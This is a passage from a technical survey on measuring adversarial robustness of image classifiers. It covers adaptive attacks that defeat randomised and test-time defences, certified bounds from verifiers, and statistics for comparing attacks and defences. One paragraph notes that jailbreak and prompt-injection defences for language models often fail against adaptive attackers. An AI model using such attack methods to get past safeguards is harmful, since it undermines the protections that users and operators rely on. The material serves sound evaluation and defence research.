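An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step. Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends each test image with randomly chosen images in the ratio 60 to 40 and averages the logits. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one, and accuracy was still about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues took gradients through the blending, with new random images at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

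Averaging can also help against a deterministic model if its loss is very uneven. For k-Winners-Take-All, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current image. This cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far lower than AutoAttack achieved on a model of this kind. A full run of 100 steps takes two million gradients per image, which is too many for a routine test.

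The threat model for a randomised defence should also state how often an attacker may submit the same image. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time because its scores were noisy. Even at the 5% rate, an attacker who submits an unaltered image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

### Steps without a usable derivative

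Some defences include a step $t$ with no derivative, or with a derivative of zero, before the classifier $c$. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real step when computing the output and substitutes a smooth function $s \approx t$ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, c(t(x)) \;\approx\; J_s(x)^\top\, \nabla_u c(u)\Big|_{u = t(x)}$$

Here $J_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of $s$. If $t$ changes the image only slightly, as rounding or denoising does, the usual choice is $s(x) = x$, which makes $J_s$ the identity matrix. In the earlier example of a model that rounds its pixels, this gives PGD a gradient to follow where the true one is zero.

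The substitute becomes less accurate when $t$ consists of many steps, which is common in defences that process each image at test time.

### Defences that alter the input at test time

The anti-adversary layer, which Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed, tries to undo an attack before classification. It takes the class $\hat y$ that the network $f$ predicts for the incoming image and moves the image towards higher confidence in that class:

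$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^k - 0.15\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma^k} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x+\gamma^k),\, \hat y)\big), \qquad \gamma^0 = 0$$

After two such steps, the network classifies $x + \gamma^2$. A single step of 0.15 is almost five times the attacker's limit of 8/255. Adding the layer to five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models raised their robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 19 points on average. The best model, trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), went from 60.53% to 79.21%.

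The first step of the derivation is enough to explain this gain. The layer strengthens whatever the network already predicts, so the final class is almost always the class that $f$ gives without the layer. Nearly the same images therefore fool $f$ and the defended model, and their robust accuracy must be practically the same. An attacker can ignore the layer, attack $f$ and submit the result to the defended model, so the 60.53% for the network alone is also an upper bound for the network with the layer.

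Alfarra and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for $f$ also fool the defended model, but concluded that the robust accuracy of $f$ is a lower bound for the defended model. Their observation supports an upper bound instead. The lower bound holds for a different reason, which is that the layer leaves correct predictions correct. Together, the two bounds imply that the defended model has the same robust accuracy as $f$.

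*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this by experiment. Running APGD on the network without the layer reduced the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%. RayS, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted class, left both at 66.6%. Square Attack had left accuracy at 80.7% with the layer, because it compares logits and the layer makes the model so confident that the logits hardly change. An evaluator who relies on Square Attack to catch masked gradients would have missed the problem.

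Alfarra and colleagues argue that attacks tailored to a defence are the least realistic kind, because real attackers often see only a model's outputs. Their defensive layer did help against some black-box attacks that use the model's output scores, but RayS, which needs only the predicted label, removes the benefit.

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated eight other test-time defences on CIFAR-10 (ε is 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the rest):

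| Defence | Claimed or reproduced | Re-evaluated | Network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Attacking the attack (HD) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step learned purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
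| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The defence slightly lowered accuracy in every case where the underlying network was already robust. Some of these differences are small, since one percentage point is ten images in a test of 1,000. The other four defences made weak networks somewhat more robust, but none came close to the robustness of ordinary adversarial training.

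Several of the claims came from transfer tests, in which the evaluator attacks the network without the defence and then feeds the resulting images to the full defence. AutoAttack suits these tests poorly because it returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the images it returns for a robust network are clean. The stable neural ODE's accuracy was 60.9% on images from AutoAttack and 52.2% on images from APGD, which keeps the perturbation with the highest loss even when it fails.

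### Purification

The last defence in the table adds noise to an image and then removes it in ten steps with a generative model, repeats this ten times, and averages the predictions. Its developers attacked it with BPDA, treating the whole process as if it left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues saw that every step is differentiable, so the approximation wasn't needed. They ran APGD for only ten steps, averaging 200 exact gradients at each step, and halved the defence's accuracy.

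The exact gradient can take too much compute or be unstable when the process is longer. Against self-supervised purification, Croce and colleagues used BPDA but averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final image. Accuracy fell to 3.7% under this attack.

Diffusion-based purification uses the same approach with a stronger generative model and often many more steps, so an evaluation can go wrong in the same ways. To judge a claim for such a defence, readers need to know whether the gradient passed through every denoising step (which requires storing or recomputing each intermediate image), how many random draws went into each gradient, and whether the attacker could submit an image more than once.

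### The case for a fixed ensemble

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Supporters of fixed ensembles such as AutoAttack can reply that adaptive attacks are a poor basis for comparing models. Each one takes days of reading and experiments, and a low result depends partly on who designed the attack.

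The evidence supports their point about skill. Alfarra and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only predicted classes, and robust accuracy was 86.0% with or without their layer. Croce and colleagues got 66.6% with another attack of that kind. Computation is also an obstacle. To test the reversal defence on one graphics processor, Croce and colleagues had to cut its batch size from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened the defence.

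A fixed ensemble avoids these differences by applying the same procedure to every model. To try to make that procedure reliable, RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation at test time. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may hold back useful research. The rules also don't exclude the dummy-class defence. When AutoAttack attacked that defence's raw outputs, it overestimated robust accuracy by at least 10 points on each of the three CIFAR-10 models, and by at least 29 on one of them. Results from the same attack aren't comparable across two models if its objective is wrong for one of them.

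The two approaches work best together. A fixed ensemble should attack the complete defence, including any relabelling step, and an adaptive attack should then run on the inputs that survive. Publishing both results preserves the comparison with other models, and the pooled figure gives the tighter bound on robust accuracy. If the adaptive attack does worse than the standard one, as happened in the original tests of two defences in the table, Croce and colleagues' advice implies that the adaptive attack needs more work. For an ordinary adversarially trained network with no extra steps, there may be nothing to adapt to, and the fixed ensemble is usually enough.

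Studies of language-model defences since 2025 have found similar overestimation. Defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) often withstand a fixed list of known attacks but fail when the attacker adapts to the defence. The overestimation is harder to measure than for images, because there is no agreed equivalent of the ε-ball and people can disagree about whether an attack has succeeded.

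## Bounding robust accuracy from below

An attack can't show how many of the surviving images still have adversarial examples. For that, the evaluator needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation of an image changes the correct answer. The certified accuracy, $\mathrm{Cert}(f)$, is the share of test images for which it succeeds. An image with a valid proof is robust, and a robust image survives every attack, so

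$$\mathrm{Cert}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$$

The upper and lower bounds differ by the share of undecided images, which survive the attack but have not been proved robust. The attack can have overestimated robust accuracy by at most that share, and a better attack could lower the estimate by no more than that.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 images. The verifier proves 430 robust, the model misclassifies 520 either unmodified or under attack, and 50 remain undecided. Robust accuracy on these images is between 43% and 48%. If an attack from a better starting point breaks 12 of the 50, the upper end falls to 46.8%, and further attacks can lower it by at most 3.8 points. If the verifier then runs longer and proves 20 of the remaining 38 robust, the lower end rises to 45%.

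Attacks are usually much faster than verifiers, so it makes sense to attack first and then verify the images the attack fails to break. It is also useful to test the verifier on a few of the broken images. If an image has both a proof of robustness and a confirmed adversarial example, the verifier has made a mistake.

### Bound propagation

The fastest verifiers compute a range for every number inside the network. If each input $x_j$ of a unit lies within $r_j$ of a central value $c_j$, then a weighted sum of the inputs satisfies

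$$\sum_j w_j c_j + b - \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j \;\le\; \sum_j w_j x_j + b \;\le\; \sum_j w_j c_j + b + \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j$$

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero, and the result is the next layer's input range. If the true class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the final ranges, the image is robust.

These ranges are often too wide. For example, a two-class network could have one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(-x, 0)$, with the true class's logit exceeding the other class's by $1.5 - h_1 - h_2$. Each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the method can guarantee only that this gap is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out a misclassification. But the two units are never both positive, so the gap's true minimum is 0.5.

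Bound propagation is therefore incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove that a robust image is robust. More accurate versions express each bound as a linear function of the input, which preserves some of the dependencies between units.

### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier finds either a proof or an adversarial example for every image, if it has enough time. Branch and bound does this by splitting the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. In the example, it can split at $x = 0$. One hidden unit is then zero in each half, and the gap is at least 0.5 in both, which completes the proof. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the bound in each half would be −0.2. The network would give that value at $x = 1$, so the verifier would return that point as an adversarial example.

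Mixed-integer programming hands the same question to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each ReLU $h = \max(a, 0)$, whose input $a$ lies between $l$ and $u$, by four linear constraints and one variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le u\,s, \qquad h \le a - l\,(1 - s)$$

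The constraints force $h = 0$ when $s = 0$ and $h = a$ when $s = 1$. The other layers are already linear. The solver searches the ε-ball for an image that gives a wrong class a higher logit than the true class, or shows that none exists. Allowing $s$ to take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier to solve, but it also makes the method incomplete.

Both approaches can take exponential time, because each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases. The number of such ReLUs depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. On average, 121 ReLUs could be on or off in the network trained to be easy to verify, and 546 in the one trained on PGD examples. Verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the first network and 136 seconds for the second.

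### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks because it treats the network as a black box, but its guarantee applies to a different model. It builds a new classifier $g$ that returns the most common answer of the original model $h$ over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(h(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the most common class has probability at least $p > 0.5$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program estimates $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

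The original model $h$ could have zero robust accuracy even if $g$ has high certified accuracy. An evaluator who combines the two bounds therefore has to attack $g$, not $h$.

The certificate also has to cover the threat model being evaluated. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified ℓ2 distance is 0.32, but the corners of the ℓ∞ ε-ball around a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 are 1.74 away, so the certificate does not cover the whole ball. More noise gives larger certified distances. It raised certified accuracy at large distances but slightly lowered it at small ones in the experiments in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

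### Attacks and proofs on the same networks

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their solver on the same test images, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The solver found an adversarial example for every image that PGD had broken, and for others that PGD had missed. The table converts their error rates to accuracies:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Under PGD | Under the solver's examples | Certified |
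|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for verification | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, trained for verification | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, trained for verification | 48,064 | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.88% | 75.81% |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for verification | 6,244 | 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
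| CIFAR-10, trained for verification | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

The first two rows give the exact robust accuracy, because the solver decided every image. PGD overestimated it by 0.27 points at ε = 0.1 and by 9.76 points at ε = 0.4, although none of these networks had a mechanism designed to hide gradients. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the overestimate was between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

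The last network was easy to verify for its size but was a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 27.07%. The network in the fourth row was very small, but 3% of the images remained undecided because its training hadn't prepared it for verification.

Evaluators can pool proofs as they pool attacks, since one valid proof is enough to certify an image. On another MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs, the solver certified 69.19% of the images. An older incomplete verifier certified 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, raising the pooled certified accuracy to 72.91%.

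Training methods can also rank differently when robust accuracy is measured with proofs rather than attacks. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) found that training against larger perturbations raised verified accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD.

### How much of the gap comes from weak attacks

A gap between the bounds can come from a weak attack, a weak verifier or both. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tried to narrow it from above by correcting three faults in PGD:

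- When the cross-entropy was close to zero, they aimed the attack at the second most likely class.
- They replaced ReLU and max pooling with smooth functions when computing gradients, because a perturbation can switch units on or off and make the original gradient misleading.
- Where PGD needed too many steps, they started it in a direction in which the gradient changes quickly.

To find that direction, they compared the gradients at the image $x$ and at a point a short distance $\delta$ away along a random unit vector $d$:

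$$u = \frac{\nabla L(x + \delta d) - \nabla L(x)}{\lVert \nabla L(x + \delta d) - \nabla L(x) \rVert_2}$$

Finding a better starting point takes two extra gradient computations. On one CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, it lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82% with a total of five gradient computations per run. With 100 steps, accuracy was below 0.1% even from random starts, so the better start mainly saved computation.

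Lee and Chandrakasan then compared plain and corrected PGD with certified accuracy on four networks trained for verification. The plain attack had five random starts, to match the corrected attack's five attempts. They took three of the certified accuracies from Tjeng and colleagues and computed the first one themselves:

| Network | Certified | Plain PGD | Corrected PGD | Share of the gap closed |
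|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% | 34% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 58% |

The corrections lowered accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute most of the gain on MNIST to the smooth functions and most of the gain on CIFAR-10 to the change of target, so the special starting direction apparently contributed less.

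The shares in the last column understate how much of the gap comes from missed adversarial examples, because the corrected attack still missed some. Tjeng's solver decided every image for the first network, so all 2.56 points of its gap came from the attack. For the other three networks, the adversarial examples the solver found show that the attack's misses account for at least 98%, 82% and 72% of the gap, respectively.

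These attacks used only 50 gradient computations per run on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, and a modern attack would probably close more of the gap. Even so, corrected PGD came within 0.15 to 0.46 points of the true robust accuracy on the last network.

### Verification in 2026

Verifiers now run on graphics processors and can handle much better classifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

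The competition report also gives results for α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained for verification, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the certified and undecided shares. It is the upper end of the interval if the model misclassifies all the other images with or without an attack, as one would expect from a complete verifier:

| Network | ε | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Upper end |
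|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide version | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide version | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, seven layers | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, wide version | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

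At ε = 8/255, the interval is only about 1.3 points wide, so stronger attacks could lower the measured robust accuracy of these two networks by no more than that. On the wide network at ε = 2/255, 1,433 images remained undecided. Running the verifier on these images alone, one at a time, would take almost 17 days.

Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change (a Lipschitz bound) take much less computation to certify. If the gap between two logits can shrink by at most $K$ per unit of ε, a gap larger than $K\varepsilon$ proves that no perturbation of size at most ε can reverse their order. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so 35.49% isn't the highest certified accuracy in that setting.

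Proofs depend on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs in finite precision. The survey *SoK* (2020) notes that an attacker can exploit this to fool some complete verifiers.

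### Models with no useful lower bound

The large models at the top of RobustBench appear to have no useful lower bound at the usual ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the best CIFAR-10 model's 74% as "robust (yet not certified) accuracy". The Constraint Relaxation attack has since lowered that figure to 73.59%, so strictly the model's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 73.59%. The same problem affects the WideResNets that most CIFAR-10 defences use, including TRADES, and the large ImageNet models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

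One reason is network size. *SoK* puts the practical limit for complete verifiers at about 100,000 neurons for networks trained for verification, and at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for others. A standard WRN-28-10 has about 2.3 million ReLUs and is usually not trained for verification. Verifiers have improved since that estimate, but the two vision transformers in the 2026 competition's CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark still had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and the benchmark used ε = 1/255. The competition also included an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but with only 18 problems for it, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel.

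An evaluator of a large model can still compare several strong attacks, but agreement between them doesn't replace a proof. Choosing a network that a verifier can handle gives a guarantee but greatly reduces accuracy. The seven-layer network at 8/255 correctly classifies 57.19% of unaltered images, which is lower than the best large model's accuracy under the strongest attack reported for it.

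## Comparing attacks and defences across many models

Large models have no useful certificates, so comparisons between them depend entirely on attacks. A study might run several attacks on dozens of models to find the strongest attack or the most robust defence. The resulting accuracies are much better evidence of which attack is strongest than of which defence is most robust, because each one is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy.

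### Keeping everything else the same

A single defence can produce several models with different robust accuracy, so a study has to name the exact checkpoint (the file of trained weights) it tested. Liu and colleagues tested 35 CIFAR-10 models from only 27 defences. One defence, ULAT, appears four times, and its robust accuracy under A3 ranges from 56.76% to 65.78%, depending on the network and on whether training used extra data.

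It also helps to reproduce a known result before trying anything new. The RobustBench documentation lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack for the checkpoint Carmon2019Unlabeled, and Liu and colleagues got the same figure for this defence, which they call RST.

Claimed accuracies should come from the original papers, because people introduce errors when they copy them from table to table. For example, Liu and colleagues list 79.67% as the claimed accuracy for neural level sets, but that figure is Croce and Hein's own result for APGD with the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein listed the claim as 43.17%.

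The value of ε needs the same care. Some papers use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. On the 0-to-255 scale, this lowers the attacker's limit from 8 to 7.905. If the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, which stores only whole numbers, the limit drops to 7.

The small difference between an ε of 0.031 and one of 8/255 can change a ranking. Liu and colleagues used the A3 attack on a model called Geometry at 0.031 and on RST at 8/255, and measured robust accuracies of 59.53% and 59.42%. Geometry's clean accuracy is 89.36%, so it loses an average of about 3.8 points for each 1/255 of ε. At that rate, raising ε to 8/255 would lower its robust accuracy by another 0.36 points and put it behind RST. The Constraint Relaxation attack left Geometry with 59.12%, the only result that differed noticeably from A3's. If that later test used 8/255, the choice of ε would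 explain most of the difference.

### Counting forward and backward passes

Attacks that take the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation, because some run the model several times per step and others add restarts or tune their own settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass. The wrapper stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image and returns the best adversarial example found by then, even if the attack itself would have discarded it.

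Running time is a poorer measure than the number of passes because it depends on the code. In the CIFAR-10 results, PGD from one library and the nearly identical basic iterative method from another both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but PGD took 282 seconds and the basic iterative method took 692.

Many attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so they use fewer passes on weak models. A fair comparison gives every attack the same maximum number of passes per image and reports how many each one used. It should list forward and backward passes separately, since a gradient-free attack needs only forward passes, and include the computation spent tuning the attack for a particular model.

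### Distance from the best known result

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each one by how close it came to the best result of all of them combined. They looked for the smallest successful perturbation of each image instead of fixing ε in advance. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest one an attack finds on image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the model is wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy at a given ε is then the share of images with $d_i > \varepsilon$, and the area under the curve of robust accuracy from 0 to some limit $\varepsilon_0$ is

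$$A = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(d_i, \varepsilon_0)$$

A stronger attack gives a smaller area. The best known result, $A^*$, uses the smallest $d_i$ that any attack found on each image, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the point at which this combined attack has broken every image. With $\rho$ as the clean accuracy, the score for one attack on one model, called local optimality, is

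$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial perturbations up to size $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. Suppose the model classifies four images correctly, and the best known perturbations have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 8$ and $A^* = 5$. If an attack finds perturbations of sizes 2, 4, 8 and 12, its area is $(2+4+8+8)/4 = 5.5$, and its score is $(8-5.5)/(8-5) \approx 0.83$.

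The score covers the whole curve, so it can be misleading about a single ε. At ε = 6, robust accuracy is 50% under the attack that scored 0.83, twice the best known result of 25%. An evaluator who cares about ε = 8/255 still has to compare accuracies at that value.

The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all miss the same adversarial examples, the best of them can score close to 1 and still overestimate robustness badly. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, so masked gradients could make them all miss the same examples.

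On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the targeted version of APGD averaged 97.6% and the untargeted version 97.5%. No attack reached 100%, which is another reason to pool several.

The same attack can score very differently depending on the library. On ImageNet, APGD scored 39.1% in its original code and 97% in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. The loss may not be the whole explanation, because the original code did well on CIFAR-10. In another test, where the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% with one restart and about 26% in a library that used five by default. The extra restarts used up the budget before the attack had tried smaller perturbations.

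### Sampling error

If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so even the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images gives accuracy under attack only to within about one point.

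Whether a difference of 0.1 points between two attacks is meaningful depends on the question. The standard error describes how much the result would vary with a new sample of images. On the same 10,000 images, a difference of 0.1 points means that one attack broke ten more images than the other. Anyone can check those ten adversarial examples, and they tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy for this test set whether or not the result would carry over to other images.

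| Question | Figure that answers it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these test images can an attacker break? | The number broken by at least one attack | Adversarial examples that every attack missed |
| How accurate would the model be under this attack on new images? | Accuracy under attack | Sampling error |
| Does attack A break more images than attack B on this model? | The number broken only by A and the number broken only by B | Chance differences between images and between runs |
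| Does attack A usually do better? | The difference on each model | Few independent defences |
| Is defence P more robust than defence Q? | An upper and a lower bound for each | The gap between the bounds |

### Comparing two attacks image by image

Images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, don't help to decide which attack is stronger. Let $b$ be the number of images that only attack A breaks and $c$ the number that only attack B breaks. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these $b + c$ images would be equally likely to fall on either side, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the counts are from an even split:

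$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A value beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the attacks were equally strong. When the counts are small, it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

On the TRADES model, Liu and colleagues measured 53.08% with AutoAttack and 53.01% with A3, a difference of seven images. Their table doesn't show how many images each attack broke alone. Here are two invented possibilities that both give these accuracies:

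| | Only A3 breaks | Only AutoAttack breaks | Probability of a split at least this uneven | Accuracy when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 53.01% |
| Case 2 | 27 | 20 | 0.38 | 52.81% |

In case 1, A3 succeeds on every image that AutoAttack does and a few more, which is fair evidence that it is stronger on this model. In case 2, the difference could easily be chance, but each attack succeeds on some images where the other fails, so running both lowers the bound by another 0.2 points. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they save each attack's result for every image.

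Both attacks involve randomness, so each should run with several seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices). If two runs of AutoAttack differ on 40 or 50 images, case 2 looks like the result of running the same attack twice. The separate runs show how much results vary from run to run, and pooling them gives the tightest bound. Comparing five pooled runs of one attack with a single run of another would be unfair, because the first has had five times the computation.

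Testing many models also produces some false alarms. With 47 models and the usual threshold of 0.05, about two comparisons would look significant even if the attacks were equally strong. A simple and cautious correction is to divide the threshold by the number of models, which gives about 0.001 here.

The same test can compare two defences under one attack. Suppose that, under attack, models P and Q are 53% and 52% accurate on the same 10,000 images, with 550 images classified correctly only by P and 450 only by Q. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 0.71 points for the difference, which makes the one-point gap unconvincing. Pairing the images reduces the standard error to 0.32 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors wide. This shows only that P is more accurate under that attack, because the attack may have searched less well for adversarial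 examples on P.

### Why the mean misleads

Suppose a new attack lowers accuracy by one point on each of ten models and by 52 points on an eleventh, which has masked gradients. The mean reduction is $(10 \times 1 + 52)/11 = 5.6$ points, which doesn't match the reduction on any of the models. The median is one point, which equals the reduction on ten models but doesn't reflect the large reduction on the eleventh.

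On the 35 CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues tested, A3 left accuracy 4.8 points lower than PGD on average, but the median difference was only 1.2 points. On 30 of the models, the difference was about three points or less. Feature scattering, sensible adversarial training, adversarial interpolation and Regularization had differences of 18 to 52 points, and these four models account for 73% of the total difference across all 35.

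Someone evaluating an ordinary adversarially trained model should expect a gain close to the median. For a new kind of defence, the four large differences matter more, because they show how inaccurate a PGD evaluation can be. The full list of results is useful in both cases, and it also makes mistakes easier to spot, such as the apparent running averages in the ACBI table.

Versions of the same defence tend to respond to an attack in the same way, so 35 models from 27 defences provide less evidence than 35 independent tests. Researchers can account for this by using one result per defence, or by checking whether their conclusion still holds when they leave out each family of defences in turn.

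### Why upper bounds can't rank defences

Let $U_P$ and $U_Q$ be the accuracies of two defences under attack, and $e_P$ and $e_Q$ the unknown amounts by which the attack overestimates their robust accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}_P - \mathrm{RA}_Q = (U_P - U_Q) - (e_P - e_Q)$$

The measured order is right only if P's overestimate minus Q's is smaller than the measured gap. An attack alone can't establish this, however many images it runs on. Proving it requires a lower bound for P above the upper bound for Q, which is possible only if P's certified accuracy is high enough.

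The claims in published papers show how much the overestimates can differ. The table lists eight of the CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues re-tested, in the order of their claimed accuracy:

| Defence | Claimed | Under A3 | Rank by claim | Rank under A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.70% | 36.21% | 1 | 8 |
| MART | 65.04% | 56.20% | 2 | 3 |
| RST | 62.50% | 59.42% | 3 | 1 |
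| AT_HE (hypersphere embedding) | 62.14% | 53.67% | 4 | 5 |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 36.31% | 5 | 7 |
| HYDRA | 59.98% | 57.06% | 6 | 2 |
| Pre-training | 57.40% | 54.76% | 7 | 4 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.01% | 8 | 6 |

Adversarial interpolation fell from first place to last. Its claimed robust accuracy was 3.66 points higher than MART's, but under A3 it was 19.99 points lower. The re-test proves that adversarial interpolation has a robust accuracy of at most 36.21% on this test set. Concluding that MART is more robust requires assuming that A3 came close to MART's true robust accuracy, because MART's 56.20% is also an upper bound. The assumption is plausible, since AutoAttack searches differently and left MART at 56.29%. However, a difference of half a point between two such models would be too small to rank them.

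Weak attacks can also make defences look equally robust when they are not. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues measured 56.0% accuracy under FGSM for both an adversarially trained model and an ensemble of diverse networks. Under the basic iterative method, accuracy was 48.3% for the adversarially trained model and 12.2% for the ensemble.

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε and against the number of steps instead of reporting one point. In their results, TRADES had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but lower accuracy at ε = 0.15. Both results could be correct, because each ε defines a different threat model. But when the order of two models changes with the number of steps at a fixed ε, at least one of the results comes from an attack that hadn't converged. The result with more steps is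 the better one to use, but the models can't be reliably compared until both curves are flat.

### The public leaderboard

RobustBench avoids many of these problems by running AutoAttack on every model with the same ε. Croce and colleagues repeat the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. Besides meeting the restrictions on model type, a new entry needs a public paper and a checkpoint, which the developers may share privately. Developers who don't provide a checkpoint can submit their own AutoAttack result, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified and may remove it later.

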